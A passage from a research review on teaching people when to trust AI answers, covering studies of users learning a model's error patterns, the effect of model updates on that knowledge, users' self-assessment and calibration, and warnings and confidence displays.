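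A warning that chatbots make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to reject. To improve discrimination between right and wrong answers, a lesson has to teach people to recognise signs that a particular answer may be wrong.

The French workshop taught pupils one such sign, that a prompt missing necessary information will probably produce a poor answer. Pupils could look for this in any subject if they understood what the task required. The errors in the Estonian puzzles were harder to anticipate. In one solution, ChatGPT treated a clock as slow when its owner believed it was fast, and students could find the mistake only by working through the problem. Knowing that a language model predicts the next word would not have helped them decide which step to check.

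## Teaching people where a particular model fails

People can also learn from a model's past mistakes which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Someone who knows that a model often fails on fractions can work out fraction problems without it, even if they don't know how the model works. Researchers have built a teaching method on this idea, first with simulated systems and image detectors and then with language models.

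### How the method works

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide the method into four stages:

1. Run the model on a large set of questions with known answers, and separate its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. Use software to find groups of similar questions on which the model errs unusually often, and to describe each group in words, such as "linear equations in one variable".
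3. Turn each description into advice about when to use the model, and teach it through practice questions with feedback.
4. Test whether people now avoid relying on the model for those questions.

Two measures help to decide which groups deserve a lesson:

- Coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all its errors.
- Error ratio = the model's errors in the group ÷ its right answers in the group.

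Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 40 of those errors come from 100 questions on fractions. The fractions group has a coverage of 20% (40 of the 200 errors) and an error ratio of 0.67 (40 wrong answers to 60 right ones). A group needs to score high on both measures. "Complex problem solving" might cover most of a model's errors, but it would also include so many right answers that a warning about it would be little use. Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones.

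### Early experiments with examples and descriptions

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) let people work out for themselves where an AI fails. Online workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages or pressed a button to let a simulated AI answer. The AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. In training, 50 workers tried nine examples, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at similar cases, and wrote a rule about when to use the AI. Their rules stayed available during a 15-question test.

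The half of the workers who wrote correct rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test, compared with 53.5 for the other half, but they may simply have been more careful. Even they often failed to follow their rules. The reported averages imply that they used the AI on about 61% of the questions it got right and 47% of those it got wrong, a d′ of roughly 0.4. If they had followed their rules, they would have separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong almost perfectly on the topics they had studied.

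The trained workers as a whole scored 58.2, about the same as an untrained group (57.6). But only the untrained workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for patterns with an algorithm called IntegrAI. The algorithm converts each image or question into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. It then looks for clusters of cases in which people would do better by relying on the AI more, or less, than they normally do. A language model drafts a description of each cluster and revises it using counterexamples. For example, one draft described highways at night in various kinds of weather. When given a busy city street that resembled the description but lay outside the cluster, the model added that the highways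 were uncongested.

All participants first saw a card with basic facts about the AI, such as its average accuracy. Some then took a short course, which the researchers call onboarding. For each cluster, they tried an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read the description and advice. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

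| | Traffic lights, with an image detector | Exam questions, with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no course | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, practice and feedback only | 80.4% | – |
| Person with AI, full course | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, advice on screen but no course | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The full course clearly helped with traffic lights but not with exam questions. Even for traffic lights, it is unclear how much the descriptions contributed. People who practised with feedback but read no descriptions scored 2.2 points lower than those who took the full course, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The practice-only group also saw examples chosen by a different algorithm.

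In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) showed descriptions of an AI's accuracy beside the cases they applied to, so people did not have to remember them. The experiment had 225 participants and three tasks: detecting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each person saw 30 cases. The simulated AI was 95% accurate on 20 of them, 40% accurate on five and 20% accurate on the other five. One group worked alone, another had the AI's help, and a third had the AI's help and also saw a description of its accuracy on the ten cases where it was less accurate.

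People with the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without descriptions on any of the tasks. The descriptions helped most clearly with identifying two kinds of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People who had the AI without descriptions identified these less accurately than people working alone, and adding the descriptions removed that disadvantage.

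Knowing that the AI was probably wrong did not always lead people to the right answer. The AI was only 20% accurate on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer on these reviews would have been right 80% of the time. But the descriptions did not detectably improve participants' accuracy on them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to overrule the AI.

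In a later review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that specific information about where an AI fails is more promising than general warnings, though they note that the evidence is limited. They cite Cabrera and colleagues' experiment as showing better error-checking and reliance across all three tasks, which overstates the results.

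### Whether a language model's errors form patterns

Stringham and colleagues tested one possible explanation for the course's failure with GPT-3.5, that the model's errors were too scattered to teach. They used existing categories, namely the subjects in MMLU (the collection of exam questions used in the earlier study) and the curriculum standards in MathCAMPS (a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems).

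| Model and questions | Groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 | Share of the model's errors in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |

Patterns did exist, but some would make poor lessons. Every mathematics subject in MMLU passed the threshold, so the lesson would be not to use GPT-3.5 for mathematics. With GPT-4o, people would have only one pattern to learn, which Stringham and colleagues consider an advantage because it is easy to remember. But it would not warn people about the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors. A lower threshold would cover more errors, but at an error ratio of 0.1, for example, a warning would apply to ten right answers for every wrong one.

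The software might also have described the patterns badly. Stringham and colleagues compared four methods by checking whether they could rediscover the known groups. A language model rated each match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a human judge's. Descriptions rated 4 were generally good enough to teach, while those rated 3 often left out something important.

The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. Its average ratings ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 across seven combinations of model and question set, compared with 2.4 to 3.1 for IntegrAI. For university-level algebra, the simple method's description included field extensions and cyclic groups, while IntegrAI's referred vaguely to complex problem-solving and logical reasoning. The ratings measure only how well a method recovers known patterns, so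 a method could score well and still add false ones.

### What people learned about GPT-3.5

The remaining explanation was that the earlier study had measured the wrong thing. Stringham and colleagues therefore taught 20 people the same descriptions of GPT-3.5 that Mozannar and colleagues had used, but tested them differently. For each exam question, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain, and they did not have to answer the question itself. They judged the same 20 questions before and after the lesson.

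Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, and the average gain was large and statistically significant (p = 0.0009). It was about 20 percentage points for people without graduate-level training in computer science and 11 points for those with it. Even if IntegrAI's descriptions were poor, people still learned something from them.

The results varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
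|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fitted none of the descriptions | 0% | 63% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions covered almost all the subjects that improved but none of those that got worse, which participants seem to have matched to the wrong description. They may have assumed that a description of the model as good at sociology also applied to moral questions. Participants expected the model to fail on moral scenarios in 16 judgements before the lesson but in only three afterwards. A lesson about where a model is reliable can therefore cause over-reliance if people apply it too broadly.

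Part of the average gain also comes from how the test worked. The right response to questions that fitted none of the descriptions was apparently "uncertain". Participants had little reason to choose it before seeing any descriptions, so some improvement on these questions was almost guaranteed.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues had first tried to recruit online workers, but even after they rewrote the instructions, only two of six seemed to understand the task. Participants took the second test in the same session, so the study doesn't show how long they would remember the lesson.

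### What joint accuracy can hide

Stringham and colleagues argue that joint accuracy, the share of questions a person gets right with the AI's help, can hide what the person has learned. Suppose someone learns that GPT-3.5 is weak at algebra and then gets an algebra problem they can't solve. They may correctly distrust the model's answer but give a wrong one of their own, or use the model's answer because they have nothing better. Either way, their score is the same as if they had learned nothing.

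This may explain why the earlier course seemed to fail on exam questions, where people alone scored only 53%. But the two studies also differed in what participants saw. In the earlier one, they saw GPT-3.5's answer and a short explanation, which sometimes admitted that the model was unsure. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that these explanations already helped people decide when to distrust the model. Stringham and colleagues' participants saw only the question and decided whether to consult the model at all, which is a different skill from telling a right answer from a wrong one. They did not answer the questions, so the study also can't show how their joint accuracy would have changed.

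The new measure has the opposite weakness, because a person can do well on it by making choices that lower their final score. When a model's error ratio is 0.5, it is still right 67% of the time. People who are right 53% of the time on their own will get more questions wrong if they refuse its help. Refusing would help only if the model's error ratio were above about 0.89, where its accuracy falls below 53%. IntegrAI avoids this problem in principle by comparing the model's accuracy with people's before recommending either.

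Distrusting a model is more useful when people can consult another source, such as a textbook or a colleague. A good test would therefore record whether people expect the model to be wrong, what they do next and whether their final answer is right.

### Checking the evidence for a single answer

People can also check the answer in front of them instead of remembering where a model tends to fail. An experiment on this appears in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and in a separate paper, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). Each of 208 online workers saw eight factual claims, along with an AI's verdict on whether each claim was true and the AI's certainty as a percentage. They could click to read the two passages each verdict was based on. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict, others read why the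 AI was certain or uncertain, and the rest read no explanation.

The explanations of uncertainty pointed out where the passages agreed or conflicted, which is a little like describing a model's failures for a single answer. Warren and colleagues expected them to be more useful than explanations of the verdict, but participants' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Participants found explanations helpful mainly when the AI was right or very certain. They rated the passages as the most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong, and 64% of them opened both passages for every claim. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations, and those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence.

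These ratings show what people thought had helped them, not whether they understood the AI's weaknesses or recognised its errors. The experiment also made checking unusually easy. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the sources were links to outside pages, and participants clicked at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time.

Warren and colleagues faced a measurement problem much like Stringham and colleagues'. In a small pilot, they asked people whether each claim was true, and people often read the passages and ignored the AI. In the main experiment, participants instead chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. That choice measures reliance more directly, but the experiment included no teaching, so it can't show whether participants would judge the AI better next time. One advantage of checking evidence over learning a model's failures is that the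 habit remains useful when a different model gives the answer.

### What happens when the model changes

What people learn about a model's failures can become misleading when the developer updates the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor using an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so a doctor who still trusts it on those patients may make worse decisions than before.

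Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which they sorted objects on an imaginary assembly line. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct AI recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the object checked perfectly, but earned nothing for doing so. At first, the AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a rule that players could learn, such as failing on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received a version that was right 85% of the time.

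Players earned more when the new version made errors only where the old one had. When it made errors in new places, they earned less than players whose AI had not changed, even though their own AI was now more accurate.

Under these payments, outdated knowledge can cost a player most of their earnings. A player who knows exactly where the first version fails accepts the other 80 recommendations in every 100 and earns $3.20. Suppose the new version makes 15 errors per 100 objects, all of them among recommendations the player has learned to accept. A player who carries on as before will accept 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, earning $2.60 and losing $2.40. That leaves 20 cents, compared with $3.40 for someone who has learned the new pattern.

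Real updates can move errors around in this way. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and calculated how many of the first version's right answers the second also got right. They call this the compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the first version gets right

Across six combinations of classifier and task, the score ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, although the new version always performed better overall. The lowest score was for predicting deaths in hospital, where the new version made errors on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. The new versions were trained on 25 times as much data as the old ones, which is probably a bigger change than most commercial updates involve.

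Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted this penalty to individual users, which improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average and by much more for some users.

Bansal and colleagues' players learned the result of every decision, so they could discover the new pattern and recover. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback. Later research summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that people often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. Telling people about an update can help restore trust after a failure, but telling them only that the model has changed doesn't show them where the new errors are.

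None of these studies taught people about one language model's failures and then gave them its successor. Stringham and colleagues' comparison of models suggests that much of what people learned could become outdated. On the same school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups above the threshold and GPT-4o had one. Someone who had learned all five and then switched to GPT-4o would avoid it on at least four kinds of problem that were no longer above the threshold, and might never notice that the model had improved.

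Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with each update. Software could produce these quickly if developers kept a suitable set of test questions, but users would still have to learn each new description. Stringham and colleagues' participants needed up to 75 minutes for one lesson and its tests, and the model they learned about was already out of date.

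## How well users judge their own ability

Users' knowledge of their own abilities should stay useful longer than lessons about one model's failures, which apply only as long as that model is in use. An update to the AI doesn't change how good someone is at algebra, for example. Teaching self-assessment could therefore be useful, if people can learn it and it helps them use AI.

### Why users need two estimates

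When a user and an AI disagree, the user should choose whichever answer is more likely to be right. To do this, the user has to estimate both the AI's accuracy and their own. A user who judges the AI's accuracy correctly can still choose badly if they misjudge their own.

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time on a set of 100 questions, and the user knows this. Working alone, the user would be right 90% of the time on 50 familiar questions and 50% of the time on 50 unfamiliar ones. For each kind of question, the user decides whether to give their own answer or the AI's.

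| What the user believes about their own accuracy (familiar, unfamiliar) | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50% (accurate) | Own answer: 45 | AI's answer: 35 | 80 |
| 90%, 80% (overconfident) | Own answer: 45 | Own answer: 25 | 70 |
| 60%, 50% (underconfident) | AI's answer: 35 | AI's answer: 35 | 70 |
| 60%, 80% (wrong about both) | AI's answer: 35 | Own answer: 25 | 60 |

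If this user knows only that they are right 70% of the time overall, they have no reason to prefer either source and will score about 70% however they choose between them. To reach 80%, they have to know which questions they are good at.

Psychologists call people's knowledge of their own thinking metacognition, and they measure it in two ways. Metacognitive accuracy is how close a person's estimate of their score is to the real score. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. People can improve on one measure without improving on the other. The distinction is similar to that between response bias and discrimination in judging an AI's answers.

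### An early attempt to teach self-assessment

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether correcting people's view of their own ability would improve their use of AI advice. It focused on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of the least skilled people to overestimate themselves most. Such people might reject good advice because they think they know better.

In the experiment, 249 online participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. They completed two batches of six questions and, after each batch, estimated how many they had got right. The AI was right on four questions in each batch. Between the batches, everyone answered four more questions. For about half, these were a tutorial that showed the correct answer and, after a mistake, explained why their choice was wrong.

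In the second batch, participants who had taken the tutorial were not significantly more accurate than those who had not, nor did they rely on the AI significantly more appropriately. He and colleagues then looked separately at participants who had misjudged their first score and taken the tutorial. The last two rows of the table give the reliance ratios described earlier.

| | Had underestimated themselves (37 people), before → after | Had overestimated themselves (50 people), before → after |
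|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| Switched to correct advice | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |

People who had overestimated themselves seemed to benefit, although their gains were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Those who had underestimated themselves got clearly worse. He et al. suggest that the tutorial showed this group that they were better than they had thought and that the AI made mistakes, which left them overconfident or put off by the AI. Participants' ratings of their trust in the AI barely changed.

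Chance could also produce most of this pattern. With only six questions, luck has a large effect on the score. Someone who expects four right answers and gets five counts as having underestimated themselves. If luck helped, their next score will probably be lower, with or without a tutorial. The two groups' scores moved from opposite extremes to 55% and 51%, near the average of 57% for all participants over both batches.

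The same problem affects the apparent improvement in self-assessment after the tutorial. The average error in people's estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but this calculation left out everyone who had judged their first score correctly. The others' average error was likely to fall even without the tutorial. The experiment had an untutored group that could have shown by how much, but these before-and-after comparisons do not include it.

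He and colleagues also found that the more people's overestimation shrank, the more their accuracy tended to improve (a correlation of −0.77). But they calculated overestimation by subtracting each person's actual score from their estimated score. Anyone who gave the same estimate both times but scored higher the second time would show less overestimation, so the correlation does not show that better self-knowledge raised anyone's score.

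### Who gains most from an AI's help

A larger experiment measured people's self-knowledge over far more questions. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 US adults to look at 160 photographs of faces and give the probability that each person was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 randomly chosen participants also saw an AI's estimate, and no participants received feedback.

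The researchers told these participants that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Participants therefore knew roughly how good the AI was, but had to judge for themselves whether they were better. The AI did better than about 94% of people working alone.

Caplin and colleagues calculated each person's calibration from the photographs they judged without the AI:

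calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

Confidence here is the probability a person gives to the answer they think is more likely. Calibration is average accuracy minus average confidence, so someone who is 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time scores −15 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated person scores zero. About four in five participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points.

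The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more. The study's 20% figure is this extra gain as a share of the 6.9 points. As a share of the accuracy people achieved without AI, it is only about 2%. AEI's *Calibration* (2024), a blog post from a US think tank, overstates the difference when it reports that calibrated workers became 20% more productive.

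Less able people also gained more, so the largest benefit went to people who were poor at the task and knew it. The regression estimates imply these gains for people one standard deviation above or below average:

| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, because they were less willing to follow it, and underconfident people lost more when it was wrong. Self-confidence thus acted much like a general readiness to reject advice. Most people in this experiment would have done better to defer more, as 68% of those with the AI's help scored lower than they would have by copying it.

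In the study by Caplin and colleagues, AI reduced the accuracy gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%. They estimated that the reduction would be 61% if everyone were perfectly calibrated, because the least able people also tended to misjudge themselves most.

That estimate assumes that calibration causes the larger gains. Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned the AI's help, but they could not randomly assign how well calibrated people were. Some other trait, such as attentiveness, might make people better at both judging themselves and using advice. Two checks make a causal effect more plausible. The result hardly changed when the analysis controlled for scores on a short intelligence test, and calibration did not predict accuracy among people who never saw the AI. Neither check shows that training people to be better calibrated would have the same effect.

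### Overestimation among ChatGPT users

People who use a chatbot throughout a task have to judge a joint performance, in which it is harder to tell their own contribution from the AI's. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and asked afterwards how many they had solved. In the first experiment, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every problem. In the second, 452 people took part, some with ChatGPT and some without, and were promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment.

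| | Average score (of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Experiment 2, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Experiment 2, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second experiment, ChatGPT users and people working alone both clearly overestimated their scores, by about the same amount, so there was no sign that ChatGPT made self-assessment worse. People's confidence in an individual answer was a weak guide to whether it was right. They were more confident in a right answer than a wrong one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, compared with 50% by chance.

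Part of the ChatGPT users' error in judging their own scores came from overestimating ChatGPT. After the first experiment, participants guessed that it would have solved about 17.7 problems by itself (a few impossible answers above 20 inflate this average slightly), but its actual average was 13.65. They thought they would have solved 11.6 without it. In a later question, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by copying in the problem and accepting the answer. People who work this way will overestimate their own scores if they overestimate the AI's.

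Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared with ChatGPT. In their model, θ is a person's skill and Φ is the function that converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion:

share answered correctly = Φ(θ)

share the person thinks they answered correctly = Φ((θ + *b*) / σ)

The term *b* is a general tendency to overestimate, and σ is the noise in people's self-knowledge. When σ is greater than 1, it pulls estimates towards 50%, so weak performers overestimate more than strong ones. In the second experiment, *b* was 0.75 without ChatGPT and 0.63 with it, while σ was 1.53 without it and 1.13 with it. By these figures, someone who solved 40% of the problems would think they had solved 63%, with or without ChatGPT. Someone who solved 80% would think they had solved 85% without it and 90% with it. The effect disappeared mainly because strong performers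 became more confident, not because weak performers judged themselves more accurately.

The best-known result is that people who rated their AI literacy, meaning their technical understanding of AI, more highly also overestimated their scores more. The correlations were 0.21 and 0.20 in the two experiments. Aalto University's announcement of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, quotes a researcher as saying that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence". But the correlations explain only about 4% of the variation in overestimation, and they cannot show that learning about AI makes anyone overconfident. Because literacy was self-rated, people who tend to rate themselves highly would do so on both measures. Self-rated skill in using AI had no detectable link with overestimation in either experiment.

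The results count against the idea that people who report higher AI literacy are better judges of their own ability. In the second experiment, participants who claimed more technical understanding were slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21).

### Confidence before and after taking advice

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied how people's confidence in themselves and in an AI affects whether they use it. In their first experiment, 200 people wrote plans for a work retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. They could ask for a plan written by GPT-4, and did so for 81% of the events.

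Both kinds of confidence mattered about equally. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking for advice by about five, and an equal rise in self-confidence divided them by about five. Among people who asked for advice, those who were more confident in themselves also copied less of it. In the delegation experiments described later, beliefs about the AI matter more than self-confidence.

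The second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or no advice on the middle two of four events. Those who received it became more confident in the AI. Their average self-confidence was no higher than that of people without advice (p = 0.999), although Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised it. Advice narrowed the range of self-confidence, leaving people who had started with low confidence slightly surer of themselves than similar people without advice, and people who had started with high confidence slightly less sure.

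None of this lasted into the final event, which everyone planned alone. There was no detectable difference between people who had received advice and those who had not in their confidence in themselves or in the AI.

The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan. Participants who saw the AI's plans wrote more complete plans of their own, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for those working alone. But they included only 17.9% of the removed steps, while people working alone included 24.7%. People may notice a false statement more easily than an omission.

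More self-confident people included more of the missing steps, whether or not they saw advice, so their confidence had some basis. In the first experiment, asking for advice had seemed to remove the link between confidence and quality. When advice was assigned at random, it had no detectable effect on that link. The earlier result may have reflected differences between people who ask for advice and people who don't.

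### Whether an AI can teach people to doubt themselves

An AI might also improve people's self-assessment by example. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the experiment on white blood cells described earlier, only novices who had practised with an AI's cautious probabilities were better calibrated when they later worked alone. All three groups became about 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate at classifying the cells.

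For the group that saw the cautious display, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.063 to 0.041. That is like a typical gap of 25 percentage points shrinking to 20. The researchers also fitted a curve relating what people said to how often they were right, using the log-odds introduced earlier:

log-odds that the cell is cancerous = α × log-odds of the stated probability

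A perfectly calibrated person has an α of 1, and a lower value means their judgements are too extreme. The group's average α rose from 0.29 to 0.55 after practice with the cautious AI. Before the practice, when one of these participants gave a 90% chance of cancer, the true chance was about 65%. Afterwards, it was about 77%. A further term, for a general lean towards one answer, was small.

The AI was cautious because its developers had trained it on people's probability judgements, so it was roughly as certain as a person would be. For one of the other groups, the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match its real accuracy. Because the AI was right 94% of the time, the adjusted version was very confident in most of its answers, giving probabilities of 10% or less, or 90% or more, for over 80% of the images. Novices who were right about 70% of the time and already overconfident had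 little to learn from that example. The cautious version showed them a level of doubt much closer to what their own accuracy justified.

They did not learn which cells to doubt. The researchers adjusted statistically for each person's general tendency towards certainty or caution, then compared how well their judgements separated the two kinds of cell before and after practice. The improvement was slight and looked about the same in all three groups, including the one that had seen no probabilities.

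*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites an earlier experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), which found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's confidence while they worked with it and stayed there after they stopped using it. This made most users' calibration worse.

The same tendency to copy an AI's confidence could explain both results. Suppose a novice is right 70% of the time and is 85% confident on average. If their confidence moves halfway towards that of an AI that is 95% sure, it rises to 90%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widens from 15 points to 20. If it moves halfway towards that of an AI that is 75% sure, it falls to 80% and the gap narrows to 10. The new experiment fits this account only for the less confident AI. People who saw the very confident AI did not become worse calibrated, perhaps because they were already so sure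 of themselves. The event planners' self-confidence did not change lastingly, but GPT-4's plans came with no stated confidence to copy.

People who copy an AI's level of doubt learn little about their own ability. Someone who becomes more modest when using a cautious AI could become less modest when using a confident one. Cautious displays also have a drawback, because a user deciding whether to follow the AI needs to know how accurate it really is. The researchers recommend keeping the accurate probabilities available and telling users when a display has been changed for teaching.

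### Self-assessment as something to teach

INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), which announced the journal version of Caplin and colleagues' study, says calibration appears to be trainable. Earlier research partly supports this. Caplin and colleagues cite several successful training studies, some with lessons of less than an hour. But in one of these, by Haddara and Rahnev (2022), feedback reduced bias without changing sensitivity, according to the paper's title. People became more realistic about how well they were doing overall, but no better at knowing which of their answers were right. The cautious AI had the same limited effect.

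*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people in five groups, some of whom received feedback intended to improve their awareness of their own thinking. The feedback made people hand less of their work to an AI assistant, but it did not make them significantly better at predicting their scores on a six-question test or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

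Participants in that experiment also underestimated their scores, by an average of half a question to one question, whereas most people judging faces or solving law school problems overestimated theirs. Teaching everyone to be more modest about their ability would therefore help some people and harm others, as He and colleagues feared their tutorial had done. Self-knowledge also depends on the task. Someone who learns that they are bad at guessing ages has learned nothing about how well they understand tax law, even if the same chatbot helps with both.

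So far, the evidence shows only a correlation between judging one's own ability well and using AI well. Training can change people's overall confidence, which may correct how often they defer to an AI, but the one experiment here that tried to teach self-assessment and then measured reliance found no overall benefit. Researchers could run a better test with Caplin and colleagues' task by training a random half of the participants to judge their own accuracy before introducing the AI, then checking whether that half gained more from its help.

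## Warnings, confidence displays and incentives at the moment of use

Training helps only if users remember it and apply it at the right moment. Developers could instead build help into the tool, such as a confidence label beside each answer or a question to consider before accepting a draft, and employers could offer a bonus for accuracy. These measures would reach everyone who uses the tool, including people who would never take a course. Developers could also keep a label current by updating it along with the model, whereas a lesson about an old model's failures goes out of date.

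Some evidence supports this approach, since physicians who had already taken a 20-hour course still did better when they saw cues about the accuracy of the AI's advice. Improving the model may not be enough, either. Blanchard and colleagues' review of AI advisers that organizations offer to the public describes a trial in which 1,298 people assessed medical scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases by themselves, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary sources. Much of the models' knowledge evidently didn't reach the people using them. But an aid, like a lesson, has to help people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

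### Warnings and stated limitations

The simplest aid is a notice that the AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance. This distinction helps explain why a notice might fail, since a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly, so they seldom show where an aid failed.

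General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not detectably change how medical students used diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues lowered people's general trust in AI as a source, but this did not detectably reduce the influence of specific false claims. Bo and colleagues tested three aids with 400 people: a disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but appropriate reliance generally did not improve. This is the pattern expected when people become more sceptical of all AI advice, whether or not it is correct. The instruction to stay sceptical, described earlier, did no better.

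Links to sources seem more useful. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. An explanation may only make an answer feel complete, without making it easier to check as a source does.

A notice does not necessarily free an organization from responsibility for errors. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

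A more specific message might work better than a general one. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 UK adults and an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. Each person rated their trust in 15 of the AI's predictions and estimated how accurate the predictions were. The screen showed the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident examples, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction.

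People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples, with average ratings of about 73 and 67 out of 100. Disclosing the weakness may have made the system seem more trustworthy. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six measures of the AI's performance. The two groups differed significantly on three of these measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy, but the differences were inconsistent. Since nobody had to accept or reject a prediction, the experiment does not show whether the message changed how much people relied on the predictions.

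Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, compared with about 3% for the messages. But much of the 31% may come from how calibration was measured. People who rated every prediction 70 would appear perfectly calibrated if their AI was right 70% of the time, but 20 points off if it was right 50% of the time. The set of cases explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

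Calibration did not appear to improve over the 15 cases. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

### Confidence labels

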